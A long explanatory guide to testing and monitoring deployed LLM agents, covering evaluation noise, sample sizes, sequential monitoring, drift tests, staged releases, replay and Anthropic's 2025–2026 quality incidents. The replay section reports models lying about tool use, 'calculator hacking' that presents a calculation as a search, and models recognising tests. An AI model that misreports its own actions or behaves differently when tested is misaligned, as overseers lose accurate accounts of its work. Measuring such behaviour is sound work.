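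Pairing doesn't remove the agent's own randomness, so some of those 18 cases might have changed even if the shop had run the old version twice. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the randomness in their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On a coding test with 164 problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduced it to between 2 and 4.

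Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce random variation. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions. At zero temperature, the agent gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance of a single answer is unchanged, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce any of it. The shop would also be testing a different agent from the one its customers use.

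An easy way to check the whole procedure is to compare two samples from the same unchanged system, which Kaplan calls a null test. The difference should be close to zero. If the shop's method regularly finds "significant" differences between two samples of the old version, its margins are too narrow.

### What a label is worth

The same mathematics gives the number of cases needed to detect a fall. Teams commonly accept a 5% chance of declaring a change when there is none, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of the stated size. For two separate samples, each needs about:

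*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The following figures are illustrative. The third column gives the number of graded conversations needed from each version or group.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Conversations needed in each |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new version, general decline | 80% and 77% | 2,940 |
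| Old and new version, fault in 0.8% of requests | 80% and 79.6% | 158,000 |
| Healthy and affected servers | 80% and 30% | 12 |

In the second row, a few faulty servers handle 0.8% of requests, the same share as in a real incident at Anthropic, and the success rate on those requests drops from 80% to 30%. This is disastrous for the affected customers, but the overall average falls by only 0.4 points (0.008 × 50). At 10,000 conversations a day, the shop would need to grade every conversation for 16 days to collect a large enough sample from the new version alone to detect the drop.

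If each trace records which server handled the request, the shop can compare the affected servers with the rest. By the formula, a dozen conversations from each group are enough, but the formula is rough for such small samples, and an exact test would need between 15 and 20. About 2,500 requests would include 20 from the affected servers, so the shop could still have its answer the same day.

The engineer may not know in advance that the server is the label to check. Trying 50 labels at the 5% level would produce two or three false discoveries on average. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which lowers it here from 5% to 0.1%. That raises the requirement from 12 conversations per group to about 25, still far fewer than 158,000. One extra telemetry field would help the shop far more than grading ten times as many conversations,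 but only if the field is related to the fault and the shop records it before the fault occurs.

Averaging over different kinds of behaviour can hide a change in the same way. Kaplan trained two small models on subtly harmful advice and tested them on several traits. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits didn't change, although two of the traits had clearly shifted.

For a general decline, there may be no label to find, so pairing works better. If 9% of the stored cases change their result, as in the earlier table, detecting a 3-point fall takes about 780 paired cases instead of 2,940 in each sample. Miller's example for a 3-point difference gives 969 questions, but the correct figure is about 730. A correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores halves the variance of their difference, but Miller reduces it by only a third.

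### Watching continuously

When nothing has changed, a significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. If the shop tests its pass rate every day, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it tests 20 such measures every day, it can expect about one false alarm a day. Retesting the accumulated data after every conversation causes the same problem, because each test is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result.

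Factories faced this problem long before software teams did. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for monitoring a deployed language model like a production line, with alarms that balance false alarms against delay in detecting a change. The simplest tool is a control chart, which plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when it leaves a band, often three standard deviations either side of its usual level. A stable process leaves that band by chance about once in 370 points, or about once a year on a daily chart. If the shop grades 1,000 conversations a day and 80% usually pass, the band runs from 76.2% to 83.8%. A drop to 60% would be obvious at once, but after a lasting fall to 77%, about three days in four would still be inside the band. The band should be based on the variation between past days, because weekends and sales add variation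 that this calculation leaves out.

Detecting a small, lasting change takes a method that accumulates evidence. Suppose 20% of conversations normally fail and the shop wants to know if the rate rises to 30%. It starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 (0.30/0.20) after each failure and by 0.875 (0.70/0.80) after each success, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. While the failure rate stays at 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, as in a fair bet. A gambler who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the shop checks the score. If the failure rate is 30% from the start, the score takes a little over 100 conversations on average to reach 20. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the general form of this rule, with an alarm at 1 divided by the accepted false-alarm rate.

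A confidence sequence is the equivalent of a confidence interval for repeated checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses one so that a tester can check the interval after every question and stop once it is narrow enough. Stopping early can save a lot of money. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that a sequential test needed 78% fewer agent runs than a fixed-size test. The tool can also return a verdict of "inconclusive", which is more accurate than a pass when there are too few runs to tell.

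In live monitoring, the betting score would be slow to detect a new fault after a healthy month because it would have shrunk almost to zero. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With these resets, false alarms will eventually happen, and the threshold determines how often. With a threshold of 10,000 and all 10,000 daily conversations graded, the shop could expect a false alarm every month or two, and would detect a jump in the failure rate from 20% to 30% after about 300 conversations.

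These figures assume that conversations are independent and that the normal failure rate is known, assumptions that may not hold for live data. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on models that predict patients' risk of disease. The monitor detected 40 of 48 planted shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three patient cohorts, and seven of the eight misses came from another, so one threshold did not suit all three. In a smaller trial, a higher threshold removed the false alarms but quadrupled the detection delay.

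The shop also has to decide which past performance to treat as normal. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated agents that learn from one another. With a baseline fixed at the start, the charts kept raising alarms as the agents legitimately learned. A moving baseline avoided this, but it also adjusted to an agent that got worse slowly enough, so the decline raised no alarm. If the refund agent loses 0.05 points a day, it will stay within 1 point of its 30-day average, well inside the band, and be 5 points worse after 100 days. The shop can use a moving baseline to catch sudden faults and, about once a month, test the agent on stored cases and compare the results with its original performance.

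### Drift in inputs and outputs

Grading is slow and expensive, so many monitoring tools look for drift in the data instead. A drift test compares recent data, such as the length, language or topic of customers' messages, with data from a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The population stability index, common in credit scoring, sorts the values into bins, compares the recent share *q* in each bin with the reference share *p*, and adds up (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*). A common rule is to raise an alarm when the total exceeds 0.2.

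That rule can fail badly on small samples. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily samples from census data with 14 features and no drift. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 samples a day, and on 1.6 days with 200. With ten bins and no drift, the index averages about 9 divided by the sample size, or 0.18 for 50 samples, so at least one of 14 features will almost always exceed 0.2. Singh also says that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms for other tests, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it.

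Even a drift test that works perfectly may detect a harmless change. If customers start writing in Spanish, the inputs change, but the agent may serve them just as well. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a chest X-ray classifier at a Canadian hospital group. A drift test detected the change in the X-rays when COVID-19 arrived, but the classifier's overall performance stayed stable. They still recommend drift tests where correct labels arrive late, as a prompt to re-evaluate the model. They also found that overall scores could hide larger changes in performance on particular diseases.

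*Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) compared the two approaches on a model that processes radio signals. An input-drift test raised alarms in 38% of the periods when performance was badly degraded and in 31% of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A monitor that estimated the model's error raised alarms in 82% of the degraded periods and 9% of the harmless ones. *WATCH* (2025) found that a standard monitor also raised alarms over a harmless change in medical-expenditure data. To avoid such alarms, *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes testing whether performance has fallen too far instead of whether the data have changed. None of these experiments involved an agent based on a language model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the type of model.

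Quality can also fall without any drift in the data. When the shop shortened its refund window, customers kept sending the same messages and the agent kept making the same decisions, but some of those decisions were now wrong. Drift tests on inputs and outputs would have missed the fault. A drift alarm is most useful for deciding which conversations to grade next.

### Quality targets and alerts

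A service level objective can cover quality as well as speed. A target of 99% acceptable responses leaves an error budget of 10,000 bad responses per million. Checking whether a system meets the target is harder than setting it, and participants in the workshops that informed the report by Rao and colleagues said they lacked performance baselines, thresholds for action and good reference answers.

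Suppose the shop exactly meets its target of 99% good responses, and its grader catches 90% of bad responses but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. Out of a million responses, the grader will flag 9,000 of the 10,000 bad ones and 19,800 of the 990,000 good ones. More than two-thirds of the flags are false, and the dashboard shows a pass rate of 97.1% instead of 99%.

The correction for grader error from the previous section would recover the 99%, but only if the shop knows the grader's error rates very precisely. If the grader flags 2.5% of good responses and the shop assumes 2%, the corrected rate comes out at 98.4%, and the shop would wrongly conclude that it had overspent its error budget by more than half. To measure the false-flag rate to within half a point, people would have to label about 3,000 good responses. For a target this strict, it may be simpler to have people label a random sample.

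Alerting an engineer to every flag would be useless here, because engineers soon stop looking when two of every three alerts are false. The rate of flags is much more informative. If the share of bad responses doubles from 1% to 2%, the share flagged rises from 2.9% to 3.8%. In a day of 10,000 responses, that rise is more than five standard errors, so a grader can reveal the change even if most of its flags are false. A single event should trigger an alert only when the harm is serious and the check almost never raises a false alarm, such as a code check that finds another customer's address in a reply.

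How urgent an alert is can depend on how fast the error budget is being used up. At 10,000 responses a day, the budget of 10,000 bad responses should last 100 days. A fault that makes 6% of responses bad would use it up in 17 days and deserves attention the same day. If 1.2% are bad, the budget lasts 83 days, and a note for the next working day is enough.

The shop also needs an alert for too few flags, since a low count may only mean that the grader is missing faults, as it did for the coffee brand that Zhang and colleagues studied. When the grader works properly, it flags about 2.9% of the shop's responses, so a sudden drop to 0.5% would suggest that it has changed or stopped working.

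When a fall in the pass rate from 80% to 77% triggers the alarm, three inexpensive checks can rule out innocent explanations. Rescoring the anchor set shows whether the grader has changed. Recalculating Tuesday's pass rate with Monday's mix of requests removes the effect of Tuesday's extra gift requests. Rerunning the stored cases several times each shows whether the agent does worse on the same work. If it doesn't, the fault may still lie in something missing from the test environment, such as one bad server. Comparing failures across the labels in the live traces can help locate it.

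## Testing changes before and during release

Customers complain that the refund agent writes too much, so an engineer proposes adding "Keep replies under 60 words" to its prompt. This small edit will affect every conversation, so the shop needs to know whether the shorter replies still tell customers what they need and whether anything else has changed, such as refund decisions. It can test the edit in stages, starting with quick checks that no customer sees and ending with a comparison on live traffic.

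| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What lets the edit proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code checks | Programs check the files and a colleague reads the edit | Broken templates, deleted instructions | Every check passes |
| Regression set | Old and new versions run the stored cases several times | Damage to known kinds of request | No kind of request gets clearly worse |
| Replay | The new version answers past customers' messages | Failures nobody wrote a test for | No serious new failure, and no known one clearly more common |
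| Shadow running | The new version handles a copy of live traffic, and customers never see its replies | Delays, high costs, trouble with live data | Speed, cost and errors stay within limits |
| Canary release | A few per cent of customers get the new version | Crashes, failing tools, large falls in quality | No alarm for a fixed period |
| A/B test | Random groups of customers get each version | Whether customers are better off | The main measure meets its target and no other gets worse |

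In *From traces to experiments*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva recommend starting with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. It should name the change, the kind of request it applies to, the main measure and the measures that must not get worse. The shop might predict that the change will cut the average reply from 110 words to under 60 without altering refund decisions or increasing the number of customers who have to write in again about the same order.

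### Code checks and the regression set

The shop keeps its prompt in the same repository as its code, so every edit has an author, a date and a reviewer. Unit tests can catch some mistakes, such as the accidental deletion of the placeholder where the harness inserts the current refund window. If the engineer deletes it, a test that builds the prompt and looks for "14 days" fails within milliseconds. But unit tests can't show how the model will respond to the new sentence.

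The shop runs its 200 stored cases five times each with the old prompt and the new one. Suppose 160 of the cases should end in a refund and 40 in a refusal. The pass rate for refunds stays at 96%, but the rate for refusals falls from 90% to 70% because the short replies leave out how to appeal. The overall rate falls only from 94.8% to 90.8%, so the shop has to compare each kind of request separately. Datadog's engineers likewise needed to know whether improving their agent, which investigates faults in computer systems, for one kind of fault had broken its work on another. The shop's engineer exempts refusals from the word limit and runs the whole set again.

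An experiment by Commey shows how easily a sensible-looking prompt edit can help one task and harm another. Commey tested five versions of a prompt on two small models, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. The table shows how many cases passed with three of the versions.

| Task | Model | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract data in a strict format | Llama 3 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
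| Extract data in a strict format | Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Answer from documents, with citations | Llama 3 | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Answer from documents, with citations | Qwen 2.5 | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Follow instructions | Llama 3 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Follow instructions | Qwen 2.5 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

The generic rules made Qwen much better at extraction and much worse at answering from documents. Each case ran only once, so chance could explain the changes of three or four cases, but not the fall from 26 to 9. The document test checked for citation marks and expected words, so some failed answers may have been correct. Commey wrote all the prompts and tests, and a better original prompt might have left less room for improvement. The results are a good reason to rerun every task's cases after any edit to a shared prompt, though they don't show that generic rules are usually harmful.

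### Turning scores into a decision

The simplest release gate compares each score with a fixed limit. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made up of eight agents. The gate promotes a version if it meets five limits:

- at least 80% of test cases succeed
- at least 90% of multi-turn research cases keep their context
- 95% of replies arrive within 15 seconds
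- at least 95% of safety cases pass
- at least 80% of answers that need evidence cite some

The gate rejects any version that falls below 70% of any target and refers smaller misses to a person. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, it ran 38 times, promoting 36 versions, rejecting two and referring none to a person.

Both rejections came in the first two runs, when only 50% of the relevant answers cited evidence. The gate therefore never caught a good version getting worse, and its limits may have been too loose to catch one. Success rates ranged from 91.5% to 100%, but a version that fell from 98% to 82% would still have passed. Comparing each new version with the current one would catch that fall.

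Maiorano had two people judge 60 of the test cases without seeing the gate's results. They agreed with the gate on 67% and 63% of cases, little or no better than chance, partly because 16 of the 20 failures in the sample were for slow replies, which a reader can't see. But a model grader also rejected 9 of the 40 cases the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features. Maiorano built the gate and tested it on a single system before its public launch, without comparing it with other tools.

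Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, which can return "inconclusive", tests whether a version has fallen below an earlier pass rate by more than chance would explain. Stopping early cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22, but this is probably close to the best case because every run passed. By the standard formula, an agent that normally passes 80% of the time would need nearly 80 runs on average to rule out a fall to 70%.

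AgentAssay also reduces each run to a "behavioural fingerprint", a short list of numbers describing features such as the run's length and use of tools, and tests whether the fingerprints have shifted. Bhardwaj, who built the tool, reports that this detected changes 86% of the time, compared with 0% for pass/fail tests. No pass rate had fallen, so there was nothing for pass/fail tests to detect, and the comparison is little evidence of how well they work. The experiments also included no planted faults, so the 86% doesn't show that fingerprints detect changes users would care about. Bhardwaj says experiments with planted faults are in preparation.

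The evaluation covered 7,605 runs on five models and cost $227. Its largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing stored traces instead of running the agent. That works for questions about a version already in use, but a new version has no traces yet, so the shop would still have to run it.

### How production failures become test cases

After the shop issued 12 refunds under its old policy, it added those conversations to its regression set. To turn a failure into a test case, an engineer copies the customer's messages and the order data from the trace, removes personal details and writes down what should have happened. The engineer then checks that the faulty version usually fails the case and the repaired version usually passes.

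In the test case, the agent has to search the policy store itself, because that is where the fault was. The shop's traces include the policy document that each run retrieved. If the test case copied that document and supplied it to the agent, every version would see the old policy and the case would fail even after the repair.

A test set built only from failures is also a poor measure of ordinary performance. Virani and colleagues suggest keeping two sets. The first is a sample that mirrors live traffic, and its overall score estimates how well the system performs in normal use. The second contains extra examples of hard or important cases, and the team scores each group separately.

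Test cases become outdated when the conditions they were written for change. A case from before the policy change might expect a refund 19 days after delivery. The current agent correctly refuses, so the case fails, and an engineer who trusts the case could change the agent to issue wrong refunds. A test set can also become outdated without any case failing, as when customers start asking about gifts and no case covers them.

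Engineers who keep editing the prompt until the same 200 cases pass may also overfit it to those cases, so that it works better on them than it does for customers. The shop can keep some cases hidden from the people who edit the prompt, and compare scores on the familiar cases with scores on fresh ones from last week's traffic. A 95% pass rate on the familiar cases and 85% on the fresh ones would suggest overfitting, unless the fresh cases are harder.

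Maiorano tried to prevent both problems by adding cases from staff use, past failures and deliberate attacks, which increased the set from 59 to 133 cases. The success rate fell as the set grew. Maiorano attributes the drop to harder questions and sees it as evidence against overfitting, but hard new cases would also lower an overfitted system's score. To tell whether the test got harder or the agent got worse, a team needs to run the current version on the enlarged set before it tests the next one.

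The test set also needs testing. Software engineers use mutation testing for this, planting small faults in a program and counting how many the tests catch. AgentAssay applies the idea to prompts, tools, models and the context an agent receives. The shop could delete the sentence about the refund window from a copy of the prompt and run the test set. If every case still passes, the set doesn't adequately test the refund window.

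### Replaying past conversations

A replay runs the new version on messages that real customers have already sent, so it can expose problems that nobody thought to test for. By replaying last week's messages, the shop might discover that the 60-word limit makes the agent answer only the first question when a customer asks three.

OpenAI has tested this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A model grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool use. The researchers used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and removed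 identifying details automatically.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares replay, a method for forecasting how often a model's behaviours will occur in live use, with the company's usual safety prompts, which come from conversations that had caused trouble before. OpenAI fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the live results, and made similar predictions for earlier models in hindsight. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. In 13 comparisons where a behaviour's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the usual prompts 7 times.

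Replay's results were less impressive when compared with a simple forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the live rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no better overall. It did better on behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer for 8 of 11. Replay greatly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

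To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replays did not reproduce the live rates, as perfect replays would have, and these mismatches explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the mismatches arose mainly because the replays used different software from the live product to generate replies, a difference they have since fixed. Without the mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

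Most prompt edits change behaviour only slightly, so errors in the replay could easily hide their effect. The shop should therefore compare the new prompt's replay with a replay of the same messages under the old prompt, not with last week's live results. Any replay error that affects both versions equally will then cancel out.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of runs in each of six traditional test suites.

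The method can miss mistakes that an agent would make later in a conversation, because OpenAI replays only one reply at a time. It stops there because the user's next message was a response to the old model. If the new refund agent asks for a photo where the old one asked for an order number, the recorded answer "48213" no longer makes sense. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so tests written for rare, serious failures are still necessary.

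### How tool results can mislead

Replaying an agent's conversation requires tool results as well as messages, and each way of supplying them can cause problems. If the agent queries the real order system, it may find that the customer has already received a refund and correctly refuse to pay again, but the grader will mark the refusal as a failure. Calling the real refund tool would be worse, because it would issue real refunds. Recorded results avoid both problems, but only if the new version makes the same calls as the old one.

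The remaining option is to simulate the tools. A language model can produce a plausible result for any call, but the result may be false. It might return "refund issued" for an amount that the real payment service would reject, and a broken version would then pass the test.

Williams and colleagues tried to make simulated tools more realistic, using about 120,000 runs of coding agents by OpenAI staff. They gave the model simulating the tools the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services. Another model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

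Fooling another model doesn't prove the results were right, especially since both the simulator and the judge used GPT-5.4 and the researchers had tuned them together. More direct evidence is that GPT-5.4's rates of bad behaviour were similar in simulated and real runs. The shop would be safer testing payments on a test copy of its payment service that enforces the real rules. It could use simulated tools only for services that have no test copy.

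### Release to real customers

In shadow running, the shop sends each live request to both versions but shows the customer only the current version's reply. The new version handles today's messages, order data and traffic levels, so the shop can compare speed, cost and refund decisions. The new version's refund tool must not move money, so anything the agent does after a refund relies on a simulated result. Shadow running also roughly doubles the model bill, and it can't show how customers would react to the new version's replies.

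For the canary release, the shop uses a feature flag, a software switch that controls which version each customer gets. Datadog puts all its code changes behind such flags and automatically halts a canary release if telemetry shows a problem. A 5% canary would give the shop 500 conversations a day, enough to reveal a failing refund tool within hours. Detecting a 3-point fall in general quality would take about six days, even if people or a reliable grader scored every conversation, so a night without alarms is weak evidence that quality has held up.

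An A/B test randomly assigns customers to the old or new version for long enough to measure a difference. For the word limit, the main measure could be the share of customers who write in again about the same order within a week. Thumbs-up ratings would be a worse choice, since people may just like the new style.

Monitoring companies have begun to build such tests into their tools for AI agents. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November that Datadog was adding online experiments, which compare versions of an agent on live traffic. Datadog's documentation, *Experiments*, explains that a feature flag assigns each customer to a version by hashing an identifier, so the same person always gets the same version. The software then uses completed traces to compare the versions' cost, token use or scores from a custom grader. The team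 can choose a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks of the results. In late November the feature was still in preview, and Datadog's customers had to request access.

Virani and colleagues advise teams to fix the main measure, the safeguards and the stopping rule before the test starts, so that nobody ends it early because of a chance good result. They also suggest that, after enough A/B tests, teams check which offline scores predicted the live outcome and give less weight to those that did not. The advice makes sense, but it comes from a company that sells the tools, and the guide's figures are illustrative, not results from real teams.

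If a problem appears, the shop can use the flag to return everyone to the old prompt within seconds. This works only if the shop has also kept the rest of the old version, including its model, tool definitions and settings. Rolling back doesn't undo wrong refunds or erase what the new version wrote into the agent's memory, which the old version can still read.

### The Claude Code regressions of March and April 2026

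In early March 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to complain that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three unrelated changes in the product around the model.

| Change | In force | What it had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Internal evaluations, which found slightly lower intelligence and much less delay |
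| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by staff |
| Length limits in the prompt | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of internal testing and a set of evaluations |

The effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At "high", Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. When users complained, Anthropic first tried making the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. It then reversed the change. Its evaluations had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. An A/B test could have measured their reaction, but only if it tracked more than speed.

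The second change was meant to save computation. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit remain available to it. After an hour without activity, the cached copy that reduced the computation for each request was gone anyway, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when the user returned. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier actions, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also prevented Claude from reusing the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

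Most of the tests missed the bug because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When it later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, the reviewer found the bug using Claude Opus 4.7 and all the relevant code, but missed it using Opus 4.6. The bug disrupted cache use in sessions resumed after an hour, so a canary release might have exposed it earlier if Anthropic had compared cache use in those sessions.

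The third change closely resembled the shop's edit. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told it to use no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. This instruction shipped with the model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations after each removal. On one evaluation, the length limits caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed them in its 20 April release.

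This method, called ablation, is simple but requires many runs. Testing a 40-line prompt with each line removed in turn, on 200 cases five times each, takes 40,000 runs, plus 1,000 for the full prompt. Ablation can also miss a fault that two lines cause independently, since removing either one leaves the other. Anthropic doesn't say how many lines and evaluations it tried or how uncertain the 3% figure is. With enough combinations, some drops of that size would appear by chance, although a drop on two models is more convincing. Reverting the edit had little downside, so it was reasonable to act on the result.

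InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching before making changes towards editing straight away. This fits Anthropic's explanation, although it doesn't confirm all her claims. Other users objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt without telling them. One pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the agent directly, but in an automated process it may go unnoticed for several tasks.

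Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever Claude Code's prompt changes, and keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for. More staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also go through a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

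Virani and colleagues think that offline evaluation and a light check on live traffic are usually enough for a small change to a prompt's wording. Anthropic's length limits were only two sentences long, though, and they passed weeks of testing. The number of tasks that share a prompt is a better guide to an edit's risk than the edit's size. An instruction that applies to every reply should go through the full process, while a spelling correction in one error message can skip most of it.

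### When the supplier changes the model

The shop controls when its own edits go live, but the company that supplies its model can change or withdraw the model. If the shop pins the version by requesting a dated model, it can test a new model before switching, as it would any other proposed change. This works until the supplier retires the pinned version.

Unlike other changes, a forced model retirement doesn't let the shop keep the model it has. The shop can only choose a replacement and adapt its prompt and harness, which is called requalification. It should start well before the deadline, run its regression set on the old model several times, and save the results. After the retirement date, it won't be able to roll back, and those results will be its only basis for comparison.

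The prompt needs retesting too. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code's harness before each model release because every model behaves a little differently. A candidate model that does badly with the old prompt may do well with a new one, so the shop should try adjusting the prompt before rejecting the model.

*Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026), a guide from Arize AI, tests a replacement model by building a dataset from an agent's own traces and comparing pass rate, delay and cost per solved problem. Cost per solved problem can be misleading if failures are expensive. Suppose a cheap model costs 1p per request and solves 80% of requests, while a better one costs 6p and solves 95%. The cheap model costs 1.3p per solved request and the better one 6.3p. But if each unsolved request takes £2 of staff time, the average cost per request is 41p with the cheap model and 16p with the better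 one.

Pinning also can't guarantee that the model behind a dated name stays the same. An unannounced change skips every stage before release and reaches all customers at once. To detect such changes, the shop can run a small part of its regression set every day. If the results shift, it can treat the change as an untested release by running the full set, replaying recent conversations and deciding whether to keep using the model. It can switch right away only if it has already qualified a second model, preferably from another supplier.

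## Tracing a failure to its cause

When the refund agent gets worse, the shop can look for the change to the system that made failures more common, or for the step that went wrong in one failed conversation. Finding the change requires many runs and a history of what changed, while finding the step requires a detailed record of one run. An engineer who has done only one of these may know that failures began on Tuesday but not what happens inside a failing run, or that the agent read the old policy but not why that policy was still there.

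A broken test environment, outdated test data or a missing permission can make a correct action look like a fault, so it makes sense to rule these out before attributing a failure to the agent, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends.

### Finding the change that made the system worse

The quickest method is usually to compare slices, which are groups of runs that share a label in the telemetry, such as the server or the customer's language. Labels often overlap, though, so a difference between two languages may have another cause. Suppose 12% of conversations on new servers fail and 3% on old ones, in either language. If nine-tenths of Spanish conversations run on new servers and nine-tenths of English ones run on old servers, 11.1% of Spanish conversations will fail but only 3.9% of English ones. The agent's Spanish may look poor, but the whole gap comes from the servers.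 The shop can confirm this by moving some Spanish conversations to the old servers.

Bisection searches the history of changes for the one that caused a failure. Suppose the agent passed 90% of its refusal cases a month ago and passes 70% now, with 64 changes in between. The engineer tests the version halfway, after change 32. If that version is bad, the fault came from one of the first 32 changes; otherwise, it came from a later one. Each test halves the number of possible changes, so six tests find one change among 64. Git, the version-control program most teams use, has a command that runs this search.

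With the agent, though, each verdict is an estimate. If the engineer calls a version good when it passes at least 80% of its runs, about 57 runs per version give roughly a 95% chance of recognising a bad one. If all six verdicts were only that reliable, the search would find the right change about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). With about 115 runs per version, each verdict is about 99% reliable and the whole search about 94%, but the search takes nearly 700 runs.

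Bisection also assumes that a single change caused the failure and that the failure persisted in later versions. The team needs to be able to rebuild the old versions, which it can't do if the provider has since changed the rented model or if nobody saved the policy documents along with the code.

Ablation, the method Anthropic used on Claude Code's prompt, needs no history. The engineer takes one part out of the current system, such as an instruction, a tool or the agent's memory, and measures whether the results improve. The agent can't run without a model, so for that part the engineer swaps in an earlier version. Sometimes no single part is to blame, as in these invented pass rates:

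| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 89% |
| New model | 88% | 70% |

When a release changes both the model and the harness, the combination can cause failures that neither change causes alone. Perhaps the new harness cuts off long tool results that the new model relies on. Adding either change to the old system then looks harmless, and reversing either one in the new system fixes nearly all the failures. The engineer has to test all four combinations of model and harness to see that the two changes interact.

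### Claude's serving bugs of August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software that serves the models. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs, and sells access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A fault could therefore affect only some customers.

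| Fault | Began | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback by 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

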